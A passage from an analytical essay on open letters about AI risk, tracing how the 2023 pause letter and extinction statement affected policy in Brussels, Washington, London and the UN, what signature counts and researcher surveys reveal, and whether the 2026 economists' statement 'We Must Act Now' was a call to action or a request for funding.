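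But the lawmakers gave another reason for rethinking the act. They wrote that the arrival of powerful, publicly available AI had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work", and mentioned the letter only after that. The original act regulated specific high-risk uses, and ChatGPT had exposed a gap because people could use it for almost anything. The Parliament would probably have tried to close the gap without the letter, but the letter may have made it easier for twelve lawmakers from rival parties to agree publicly in April that the act needed to change.

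Von der Leyen used the other letter in her *2023 State of the Union Address* on September 13. She read out the whole extinction sentence, attributing it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts, then called for a global body to assess AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Her main proposal on AI was to quickly adopt the AI Act, which she traced to a commitment from before she took office in 2019. A few minutes after reading out the warning, she announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to start-ups to train AI models.

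### Washington

On March 30 a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the pause letter. "We have seen the letter," she said, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. She said the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, already addressed many of the same problems, and she repeatedly mentioned a "comprehensive process" that was under way. Some work had also begun in Congress, where Senator Gary Peters said his committee had recently held a hearing on AI and would hold more.

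Five weeks later, on May 4, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic and told them they were responsible for the safety of their products. Biden dropped in, and PBS's *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress* quotes Jean-Pierre as saying that Biden had been "extensively briefed on ChatGPT". According to the fact sheet reproduced in CNAS's *New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), the administration also announced that developers would submit their models to a public evaluation, and presented the new measures as building on its earlier work. All this happened before the extinction statement came out.

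In July, seven companies agreed to voluntary rules on safety and security. Biden's executive order followed at the end of October, timed to coincide with the British summit. It required developers to report training runs and safety tests to the government for AI systems more advanced than any that then existed. This resembles the pause letter's demand for "oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems", but AI governance researchers were also arguing in 2023 that governments should concentrate on the few models that needed the most computation. Little connects the commitments and the order to the letters beyond the fact that they came later.

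### London

The British government changed course more visibly than the others, as Oliver Ritchie, Markus Anderljung and Tom Rachman of the Centre for the Governance of AI describe in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that promised to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself. Ministers were aware of ChatGPT, but thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on the models behind it. They also announced a £100 million taskforce, chiefly to give Britain its own AI capabilities and encourage people to adopt the technology.

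By the end of June, Sunak had redirected the taskforce towards safety and announced an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He chose Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter, to run the taskforce. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind.

Hogarth's appointment probably wasn't a direct result of the letter, though it looks like one. He had also written publicly about the race to build AI ("We are not powerless to slow down this race"), and his signature is mostly evidence of what he already thought. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited the letter in a parliamentary debate on a data protection bill and argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe.

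The timing makes it hard to credit the extinction statement with the change. Punching Up's *The AI White Paper Explained* (2023) reports that Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on May 24, six days before the statement came out, and that they discussed "existential threats" from AI. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the three men also argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one less than two weeks after the statement, which left little time to plan it from scratch. The case the executives made in private seems to have mattered more than the one they later made in public.

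Neither letter asked for a summit. A House of Lords committee had suggested one in 2018, for a different purpose, and the members of the European Parliament had asked for one in April 2023, citing the pause letter among their reasons. If the letters contributed to the Bletchley summit, it was mainly by helping to make catastrophic risk a respectable subject for it. In a speech at the Royal Society shortly before the summit, Sunak quoted the extinction sentence and also said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate".

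Twenty-nine signatories, including the United States, China and the EU, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which noted particular risks from frontier AI in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. Governments and developers agreed to work together on testing models, but none agreed to stop training them.

*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) examined this episode using policy analysis that emphasises the role of ideas, and found that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and a frame that presented AI as a threat to humanity. This is some of the best evidence that framing mattered in 2023. Ministers already knew about ChatGPT in March, and the main change by the summer was in how they understood the problem. But Cheung traces the start of the crisis to the release of the models, so the study is stronger evidence for the influence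 of the extinction frame than for that of either letter. The shift was also limited, since Sunak's government created institutions and held meetings but hardly changed its position on legislation.

### The United Nations

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, responded to the pause letter within a day. Fox News reported that the agency urged governments to implement its recommendation on the ethics of AI, which its member states had endorsed in November 2021. The Future of Life Institute presented this as an early sign that its letter was building political will. The letter's effect here was real but small, because UNESCO was using the publicity to promote an existing text.

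UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded to the extinction statement on June 12, telling reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war and that "we must take those warnings seriously". He did not name the statement, but a reporter's question referred to "this letter signed by 350 of the top scientists". The press conference, transcribed in *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, was about disinformation on digital platforms, and Guterres warned that fears about generative AI must not distract from the damage technology was already doing.

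He also said that he would set up an advisory body on AI, and that he would welcome an agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency if member states wanted one. OpenAI had made a similar proposal, and its chief executive had recently met Guterres and his senior managers. In July, in his *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres recalled telling the General Assembly six years earlier that AI would have a dramatic impact. He said that generative AI itself had shocked him since then.

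### Would governments have acted anyway?

ChatGPT is the strongest rival explanation. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. *Governance fix?* (Ulnicane, 2025) treats ChatGPT's launch as the start of the controversies that led to the first international initiatives on generative AI, including the British summit. Without ChatGPT and the models that followed, the 2023 letters might not have been written, or might have had no readers outside the field.

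ChatGPT had already been public for four months when the British government decided that rules for such models were premature. ChatGPT explains why politicians were paying attention to AI that spring much better than why some of them began to talk about extinction. Its users mostly encountered a helpful program that made things up, and a politician who tried it could just as easily have worried about homework or propaganda.

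Several events between mid-March and the end of May could explain the British government's change in approach. GPT-4, a clear improvement on its predecessor, came out in mid-March. The pause letter followed, Hinton left Google at the start of May so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, the chief executives met Sunak, and the extinction statement appeared at the end of the month. The effects of these events are hard to separate because they involved many of the same people. Hinton's resignation made his signature on the extinction statement more newsworthy, and the executives who lobbied Sunak were among its most prominent signatories.

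The extinction statement came too late to start the change in Britain, or to cause the White House meeting or the European lawmakers' promise. Its documented use was in quotations by Guterres, von der Leyen and Sunak, who were all already working on AI policy. The pause letter came early enough to have influenced all of these steps, and it is known to have reached the people drafting the AI Act. A reasonable guess is that the AI Act and the executive order would have looked much the same without either letter, while the Bletchley summit might have paid less attention to catastrophic risk. But the executives' access to Sunak may have been enough to secure that attention without the letters.

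### What the organisers and signatories concluded

In September 2023 the institute said in the press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". That claim is too strong, since senators were holding hearings before the letter appeared and Guterres had been raising AI for years. The release also lists what had happened since the letter, including a stronger draft of the EU's law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the Guardian that month that the letter had more impact than he expected and had made it socially acceptable to voice fears about AI that people had been keeping to themselves.

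Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed, also considered the letter a success. "We put the safety issue and the risk issue on the public agenda," he said in Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*. He said the signatories had never thought an immediate pause realistic and had proposed one "for concreteness, to get the discussion going". This doesn't quite match the institute's statement two days after the launch, which described a pause by the competing companies as its "central hope". Some signatories may well have seen the pause as a conversation starter all along, but saying so also makes the letter easier to defend now that nobody has paused.

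Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford who had signed, claimed only that politicians could now discuss the harms of AI in a way they could not before. In the same article, Hendrycks, whose research the pause letter cited, said that a company that stopped would only fall behind its competitors, so goodwill would never be enough and some outside authority would need the power to stop all of them at once.

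### Which policies lasted

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending its requirement to report training runs. His administration later renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's AI Safety Institute continued its testing work, but ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Ritchie and colleagues found that a year later it had still not delivered them.

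The summits continued, but their emphasis changed. At Seoul in May 2024, leading developers, including Meta, promised to adopt safety frameworks for their frontier models. By the Paris summit in February 2025, much of the earlier concern had gone. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes Bletchley as unique in taking seriously, at least implicitly, the possibility that the companies might build artificial general intelligence. Of the developments the Future of Life Institute listed in September 2023, only the EU's law still places binding obligations on the companies.

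## What does a signature tell us?

When Ursula von der Leyen and António Guterres repeated the extinction warning in 2023, they treated its signatures as evidence of what experts believe. How good that evidence is depends on how the organisers worded the warning and whom they asked to sign it.

### Why letters end up short and vague

Suppose someone is drafting a letter about AI and plans to invite 100 researchers to sign it. Ninety of them agree that outside experts should test powerful models, 70 agree that governments should license the companies that build them, and 40 agree that the companies should pause for six months. None of the researchers will sign a letter that contains a claim they reject.

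If opinions on these claims are independent, someone who supports licensing is no more likely than anyone else to support a pause, and the drafter can multiply the shares. A letter that demands testing and licensing gets 100 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 signatures. With the pause added, it gets 100 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 25.

People who support one of these measures are probably somewhat more likely to support the others. In the extreme case, everyone who wants a pause also wants licensing, and everyone who wants licensing also wants testing. The number of signatures then equals the support for a letter's least popular claim, so 70 people sign the letter on testing and licensing, and 40 sign the one that adds a pause. The number could also be lower than under independence. The 40 supporters of a pause might consist of the 10 people who reject testing and the 30 who reject licensing, perhaps because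 they think weaker measures would give companies an excuse to carry on. Nobody would then sign the letter that includes all three claims.

Under these assumptions, adding a claim never gains a signature and usually loses some, so drafters have a reason to cut claims. They also have a reason to be vague. Suppose the drafter replaces all three claims with a sentence about taking the risks of AI seriously, and researchers sign if they can read it as a claim they accept. If their opinions on the three claims are independent, only 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.8% of them reject every reading, so about 98 sign.

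| What the letter demands | Signatures if opinions are independent | Signatures if the groups are nested |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, licensing and a pause | 25 | 40 |
| Testing and licensing | 63 | 70 |
| Testing | 90 | 90 |
| Something readers can take as any of the three | 98 | 90 |

The vague letter collects at least as many signatures as any other, but those signatures carry the least information. Someone who sees 98 names under it can't tell that only 40 of the people invited support a pause. The one-sentence extinction statement has the same weakness, since a signatory could take "global priority" to mean research grants or an international treaty.

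Long texts can still collect thousands of signatures. In June 2026 a working group of 16 people, most of them mathematicians, published the Leiden Declaration (2026) on the use of AI in mathematical research. It makes more than twenty recommendations, from disclosing the use of AI in papers to regulating the AI industry. Its *Signatories* page lists 4,440 people.

The Leiden Declaration took eight months to write and drew on comments from other mathematicians, which gave the drafters a chance to soften claims that many would have rejected. Some of its wording is also compatible with very different views. For example, it asks mathematicians to consider developers' values when deciding which AI tools to use, "or whether to use them at all", so both people who are enthusiastic about AI and people who don't use it can sign.

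Signatories of the Leiden Declaration could add a comment on its website, and some used it to disagree with the text's tone or scope. One wrote that the real situation was much worse than the wording conveyed. Another endorsed the declaration's values but wanted to go further. Two signatories of the Russell-Einstein manifesto had qualified its wording in a similar way in 1955. Signatures with reservations count the same as any others in the total.

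### Why people signed the pause letter

The worked example assumes that people sign only what they agree with. But *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) found that many early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter signed it without fully agreeing with it.

The Future of Life Institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry before it published the letter. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did the study for a course. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through a form or a written reply.

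Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. Several also disagreed with the text. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line". An anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

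They signed anyway because they wanted someone to pay attention. Some were thinking of the developers. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, said the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was thinking of governments, and said that regulators would make a difference, unlike a thousand signatures. Others mainly wanted to reach the public. James Koppel, a software researcher who worried most about extinction, would have done a lot to convince even one person to take the risks more seriously.

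Unlike Koppel, most of the people Struckman and Kupiec heard from did not expect an apocalypse. They talked about problems they could already see or thought were close. Most mentioned job losses. Others worried about misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots or the power of a few companies, and Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in poorer countries. Many of these worries stemmed from companies releasing systems whose inner workings nobody understood.

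They also disagreed about what should happen next. Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work, but Koppel thought nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4. Their shared views were much vaguer. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast, and none thought the free market could be left to manage it alone.

Press accounts gave a different impression. Struckman and Kupiec complained that only a few well-known signatories, such as Elon Musk and Max Tegmark, had got their own opinions across, while everyone else had become a generic supporter of the letter. That July, for example, Taylor wrote in Fortune that the signatories had pointed to a possible superintelligence that could threaten civilisation. The letter did raise that possibility, but many signatories were worried about something else.

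The study's sample may be skewed, because about three quarters of the people the students emailed did not reply, and those who did may have had the most complicated feelings about the letter. Hindsight may also have affected the answers. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when it was already clear that the labs were not going to pause, and signatories could easily have remembered their expectations as more realistic than they were. But hindsight can't explain why someone would admit to signing a letter they had not fully read.

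### What a count leaves out

People who come forward over AI risk may have quite different views from AI researchers in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at between 40% and 60%. The median was 5% among researchers who answered a nearly identical question in the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The gap has several possible causes, including more than two years of AI progress between the surveys, but self-selection is probably an important one. Selection is even stronger for open letters, because people who disagree with a letter don't sign it.

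Organisers rarely know how many people declined to sign. In *Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics*, Ganapathy invited members of a mathematicians' mailing list to sign the declaration and share it. After enough rounds of forwarding, nobody can say how many people saw the invitation, let alone how many decided against signing. The 1985 pledge against Star Wars funding was unusually informative because its organisers could report what share of the faculty at the top physics departments had signed.

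Nobody has such a figure for the AI letters, but the size of the field gives a rough sense of scale. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) identified 165,226 people who wrote AI-related papers that appeared on a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024. If all 31,810 signatories of the pause letter had been among them, they would have made up less than a fifth of the total, and many signatories worked in other fields.

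A signatory from another field may still be worth listening to. The students' interviewees included a philosopher and a professor of psychiatry, and a labour economist may know more about AI's effect on jobs than someone who designs neural networks. AI researchers are also not trained forecasters. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, was 0.38%. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, so neither is the obvious authority.

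A few dozen signatures from prominent AI researchers are enough to refute the claim that nobody who works on AI takes the risk of extinction seriously, however many of their colleagues refused to sign. AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes a similar case for surveying AI researchers even though their forecasts may be unreliable.

### False names and how to prevent them

The signatures also have to be genuine. Early versions of the pause letter's list included Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, neither of whom had signed. Readers could dismiss Xi's name as a prank, but LeCun's was plausible, and it made a leading sceptic of extinction risk appear to support the letter until he publicly denied signing it.

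Even the total number of signatures is uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 about two months after the launch, but the Future of Life Institute's archive listed 31,810 three years later. Entries that the institute had not yet checked, or later rejected, could explain the difference.

The Center for AI Safety checked each name individually for its extinction statement, which was manageable for about 350 people but would be slow for thousands. The organisers of the Leiden Declaration automated most of the checking. Signatories could confirm an email address or use ORCID, a free service that gives researchers a permanent identifier to distinguish them from others with the same name. Of the first 100 entries on the Leiden Declaration list, 66 had an ORCID label, 31 had a verified email address and three had neither.

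These checks make it much harder to add someone else's name. But two names appeared twice among those 100 entries, once with each label and at the same university, so the total of 4,440 probably counts some people more than once. Anyone can register with ORCID, so the label shows that a signatory controls an account, not that they are a mathematician. Neither check could have revealed that Vardi disagreed with nearly everything he had signed.

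### What surveys of AI researchers show

A survey's organisers, unlike a letter's, choose whom to ask and know how many did not answer. In October 2023, about half a year after the pause letter, the research group AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published at any of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Grace and colleagues report that 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part.

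Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But they did not agree on slowing down. The survey asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. 35% chose slower progress, 39% chose faster progress, and 27% chose the current speed.

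Many AI researchers shared the worry behind the 2023 letters, but only a minority supported the slowdown that the pause letter called for. This would have been hard to learn from the letters, because researchers who worried about extinction but wanted faster progress had no letter to sign that expressed both views.

Concerned researchers might also be more willing to answer a survey. AI Impacts tried to limit this by paying respondents and describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. It also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was also 5%, which suggests that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the headline figure.

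That doesn't answer critics of the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to its framing, and O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a probability of extinction hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. They ran their own survey in June and July 2024, which instead asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

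Only about 3% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Asked to weigh benefits against risks, 87% said the benefits were greater or the two were balanced.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as evidence that extinction is too prominent in public debate. It shows that extinction was rarely researchers' main worry, but it is compatible with the earlier survey, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which they may consider certain. In the 2023 survey, too, more respondents had substantial or extreme concern about false information (86%) than about any other scenario.

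The 2024 survey is larger but probably less representative. The researchers invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses. They give a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which matches the number of responses analysed.

More recent evidence suggests that researchers have become warier. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Almost all favoured measures to make development more transparent, but they were split on whether regulatory "red lines" were a good idea. The public call for international red lines came out that September. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how the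 whole field would have divided, but they do show that experts can disagree about a demand even when it has eminent supporters.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, only 35% preferred slower progress. It is plausible that opinion shifted after three years of rapid advances, but the 2023 question was about AI progress in general, and some researchers may want to restrain frontier models while speeding up everything else.

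### Two opposed lists

On July 18, 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement, BCS (formerly the British Computer Society) published its letter opposing "A.I. doom". Its roughly 1,370 signatories, most of them based in Britain, included company founders and academics. They declared that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about it. Taylor reports that BCS also called the proposed pause unrealistic and said it would help bad actors.

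The BCS letter drew about four times as many signatures as the extinction statement, and the pause letter drew more than twenty times as many as the BCS letter. These counts don't show which side more experts supported, because BCS could draw on a national profession and the pause letter had Musk's name and worldwide publicity.

The two camps also agreed on more than their slogans suggested. The BCS signatories wanted strong regulation, international cooperation and a code of conduct, and the pause letter called for new regulators and shared safety rules. BCS wanted licensed professionals to create and manage AI, a natural demand for a professional body.

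Many researchers would have fitted neither list well. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists, about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as human extinction. That group could have agreed with BCS that AI would probably be a force for good, but not that it posed no existential threat.

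## When is a letter a call to action, and when is it a request for funding?

An AI optimist and a pessimist could both have signed *We Must Act Now*, which economists published on July 13, 2026. The statement is 88 words long, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*. It says that AI may become far more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. The change might bring large-scale job losses as well as higher living standards. The statement therefore calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to urgently study "the economics of transformative AI" and create "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people.

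Four economists organised the statement. Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Ajay Agrawal teaches at the University of Toronto, and Tom Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Anton Korinek, of the University of Virginia, is on leave as head of Transformative AI Economic Studies at Anthropic, according to Buie-Moltz's *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*. They started with just over 200 signatories, 16 of them Nobel laureates. Within days there were close to 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, ranging from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson on the right. PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers* counted ten early signatories with ties to Anthropic and six with ties to OpenAI.

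News reports differed on what the statement asked for. The Reuters story in BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026) presented it as a call for governments and technology leaders to create policies and institutions. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026) recast it as a demand for regulation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, called it "a demand for the infrastructure to see clearly". Ethier (2026), in *Dozens Of B-School Profs Warn*, noted that it offered no policy prescriptions.

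### Karpf's objection

The political scientist Dave Karpf thought the statement had almost no content. "This isn't a call-to-arms," he wrote. "It's a request for research funding." He asked what academic economist would deny that AI might keep improving, that this might affect the economy, and that economists ought to think about it. He compared it to a letter in his own field warning that American elections might become more polarised and that governments should therefore fund a lot of political science, which practically every political scientist would agree with.

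Karpf also argued that AI companies depend on a widespread feeling that enormous change is close, so whenever a couple of months pass without public talk of it, someone manufactures that talk with a manifesto or a sign-on letter. In his view, the content hardly matters as long as the title is alarming and the names are famous. He counted the 2023 pause letter and *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, as examples.

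These two arguments are easy to confuse, but they differ in who benefits. Research grants help economists, whereas steady talk about the future would help AI companies and their investors. Readers can check the first argument against the statement and what its organisers have said and done, but testing the second would take years of news coverage.

### What the organisers wanted

The statement mentions no funder or sum of money. Seven words of its final sentence are about understanding the economics of AI, and twenty are about building things to steer it. Word counts prove little, but reading the statement as only a research proposal would mean ignoring most of that sentence.

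Still, two months later the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, listed a volume by three of the four organisers with a title close to those seven words, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026). Books like that take much longer than two months to prepare, so the organisers were already building the field that they were asking colleagues and officials to take seriously.

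Cunningham had been asking for more work in this field since at least the previous autumn. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025), written after a conference in October 2025, listed what was missing, including forecasts of AI's economic effects and better theories and measures of its capabilities. He felt bad about scolding others for not doing this work, so he added tentative guesses of his own. *Economists, mobilize*, by his METR colleague joelbkr, later quoted a three-line argument of Cunningham's that looks a lot like an early version of the statement. Cunningham argued that there was a more than 10% chance that AI would exceed human performance on virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, that this would be an unprecedented shock to society, and that the economics profession should treat it as urgently as the Second World War or COVID.

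If the organisers modelled their text on that argument, they removed nearly everything a colleague could have disputed. They replaced the probability with "may" and superhuman performance with "radically more powerful". They also extended the demand from one profession to three groups. The earlier version was a plea for economists' time. The essay that quotes it suggests experiments on how AI affects technical work, regular surveys of workers and new growth models, and includes a call for economists to persuade their colleagues to join in. All of that costs money, but the author's complaint was that capable people were working on less important questions.

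Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that he wanted economists and policymakers to take the disruption more seriously, and named better data as one of his highest priorities, according to Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*. He has an obvious stake in data, since his lab runs the Canaries Dashboard, which was built with the payroll company ADP and tracks 4.6 million workers. The dashboard shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI shrinking by more than 4% a year. But better data is also needed. Lichtenberg describes an analysis by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, which found that five common measures of a job's exposure to AI disagree most about the jobs people consider most at risk.

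In the press release from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Cunningham called for a coordinated effort to clarify a confusing situation. The other two organisers talked mostly about institutions. Korinek said that societies could not improvise them in the middle of the transformation, and Agrawal wanted to "re-architect our political and economic systems", which would take more than research funding.

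### Why some economists refused to sign

In the best-known refusals to sign the statement, economists objected to the half of the sentence that was not about research funding. This suggests that they did not read the statement as a request for research money.

Andrew McAfee, who has worked with Brynjolfsson on these questions for 15 years, explained his refusal in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, a post in his newsletter, geekway. He enthusiastically supported the call to understand AI's economics, and he and Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that does this for businesses. But he objected to "guardrails" because he thought it unwise to build new controls before anyone knew what the harms would be. His own version of the statement keeps the research and replaces the guardrails with "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively". It is much closer to what Karpf thought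 he was reading.

John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected to the same words. In a post quoted by Axios, he wrote that he was glad no policymaker had decided to "steer" the development of the steam engine.

The economics writer Noah Smith refused to sign because the demand was too vague. Smith (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, worried that the organisers might follow up with specific policies, and that the public would then associate everyone on the first list with them. He thought the text already contained one. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who had argued for years that AI should complement workers, wrote that he had felt unable to sign the first version and had helped revise it. He did not say which words he changed. Smith guessed they were the ones about steering, which he considers nearly impossible because inventors rarely know whether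 a technology will replace workers or help them. Brad DeLong, who republished Smith's essay, compared the statement to a marketing funnel for some faction's agenda, but was not sure he would have refused to sign "such a slender thing".

In *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026), Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed the statement, called it "too weak" because it set out no principle for governments to follow. Acemoglu told the same newsletter that he still found the most dramatic forecasts about entry-level jobs unrealistic, but that losing even 10% of jobs within a decade would be hugely disruptive.

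Karpf was right that the text commits nobody to anything. But he assumed that no economist would object, and McAfee, Cochrane and Smith did. He also underestimated how seriously some signatories took the idea of steering AI.

### What followed the statement

The large sums for this kind of research came before the statement. On June 10, 2026, Anthropic committed $200 million to research on policies that might help people through AI's economic effects (Fortune, 2026). The company paired this with a $150 million fellowship programme in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Two days earlier, OpenAI (2026) had opened a programme for outside economists to study AI's effects with the company's tools and data. The OpenAI Foundation had also promised an initial $250 million for measurement, help for workers and new ways of sharing the gains, according to The American Bazaar. On a much smaller scale,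 Schmidt Sciences (2026), whose co-founder Eric Schmidt signed the statement, had awarded just over $3 million in January to 19 field studies of AI and jobs.

Some funding announcements followed the statement, but they continued earlier plans. Nine days after it, Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) explained how the company would spend its $200 million. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund can support roughly 7 to 40 projects, and few of the nearly 2,000 signatories can expect to run one. In August OpenAI gave $1 million to 14 policy projects, but it had asked for proposals earlier in the year, Semafor reported.

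Korinek helped to organise a call for more research a month after his employer promised $200 million for such research. This partly fits Karpf's suspicion, since academic economists had reason to expect that attention to the subject would bring in money. But it also means the organisers hardly needed a public statement to get the attention of the most likely private funders.

The statement had no visible effect in Washington either. House Democrats held a listening session on AI the next day, with jobs on the agenda, but Guggenheim found that many senior Democrats preferred to wait until after the November elections to offer legislation on the most powerful models. There were already plenty of proposals. Two weeks before the statement, Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) had described a flurry of them as "a soup, not a plan". The organisers could have endorsed a proposal such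 as wage insurance or better unemployment benefits, but they would probably have lost Cowen's or Krugman's support.

### Four kinds of demand

Part of the disagreement over *We Must Act Now* comes from treating "call to action" and "request for funding" as the only two options. Signatories can use a letter to do at least four things. They can ask for recognition that a problem is real or important. They can ask others to act, for example by asking a company to stop something or a government to ban it. They can make a commitment themselves. Or they can ask for resources, such as money, staff, data or computing power. Many letters combine several of these, usually with one much better developed than the rest.

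Five questions help to distinguish a call to action from a request for funding: who must act, what would count as compliance, what the deadline is, who would pay, and who would benefit. The question of compliance matters most for a call to action, because if no one can tell whether a demand has been met, no one can be shown to have ignored it. The questions of who would pay and who would benefit matter most for a request for funding, especially when the signatories would receive the money.

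The table applies the questions to six texts, including the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it.

| Text | Main demand | Who must act? | What would count as compliance? | By when? | At whose cost? | To whose benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Research Priorities* letter, January 2015 | Resources | Researchers and, by implication, funders | More research on safe and beneficial AI, amount unspecified | No date | Funders | The public, and researchers in the field |
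| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | Self-commitment | The signatories | Taking no part in developing or trading the weapons | From signing | Signatories who turn down the work | People the weapons might kill |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Action by others | AI labs, or governments if the labs refuse | A public, verifiable pause in training beyond GPT-4 | Immediately, for at least six months | The leading labs | The public, and competitors who are behind |
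| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Recognition | Not specified | Unclear | No date | Not specified | The public, and safety researchers if grants follow |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Action by others | Governments, by implication | A ban, with two conditions for lifting it | No start date | Companies trying to build superintelligence | The public |
| *We Must Act Now*, July 2026 | Recognition | Economists, policymakers and technology leaders | Unclear | "Now" | Not specified | Workers, and economists who study AI |

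By these tests, *We Must Act Now* is mainly a request for recognition. It also contains a request for resources and a demand for action, but both are so undeveloped that no reader can tell what would satisfy them, and journalists were free to choose between them. The extinction statement is similar, except that its organisers did not pretend to demand anything. The economists promised a call to action in their title but did not deliver one in the text, which makes Karpf's irritation easier to understand.

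The last column also shows why self-interest is a poor test on its own. A pause in 2023 would have helped companies trailing OpenAI, and at least two heads of smaller AI companies signed the letter calling for one, but the letter was not a request for funding.

### The 2015 letter and Musk's $10 million

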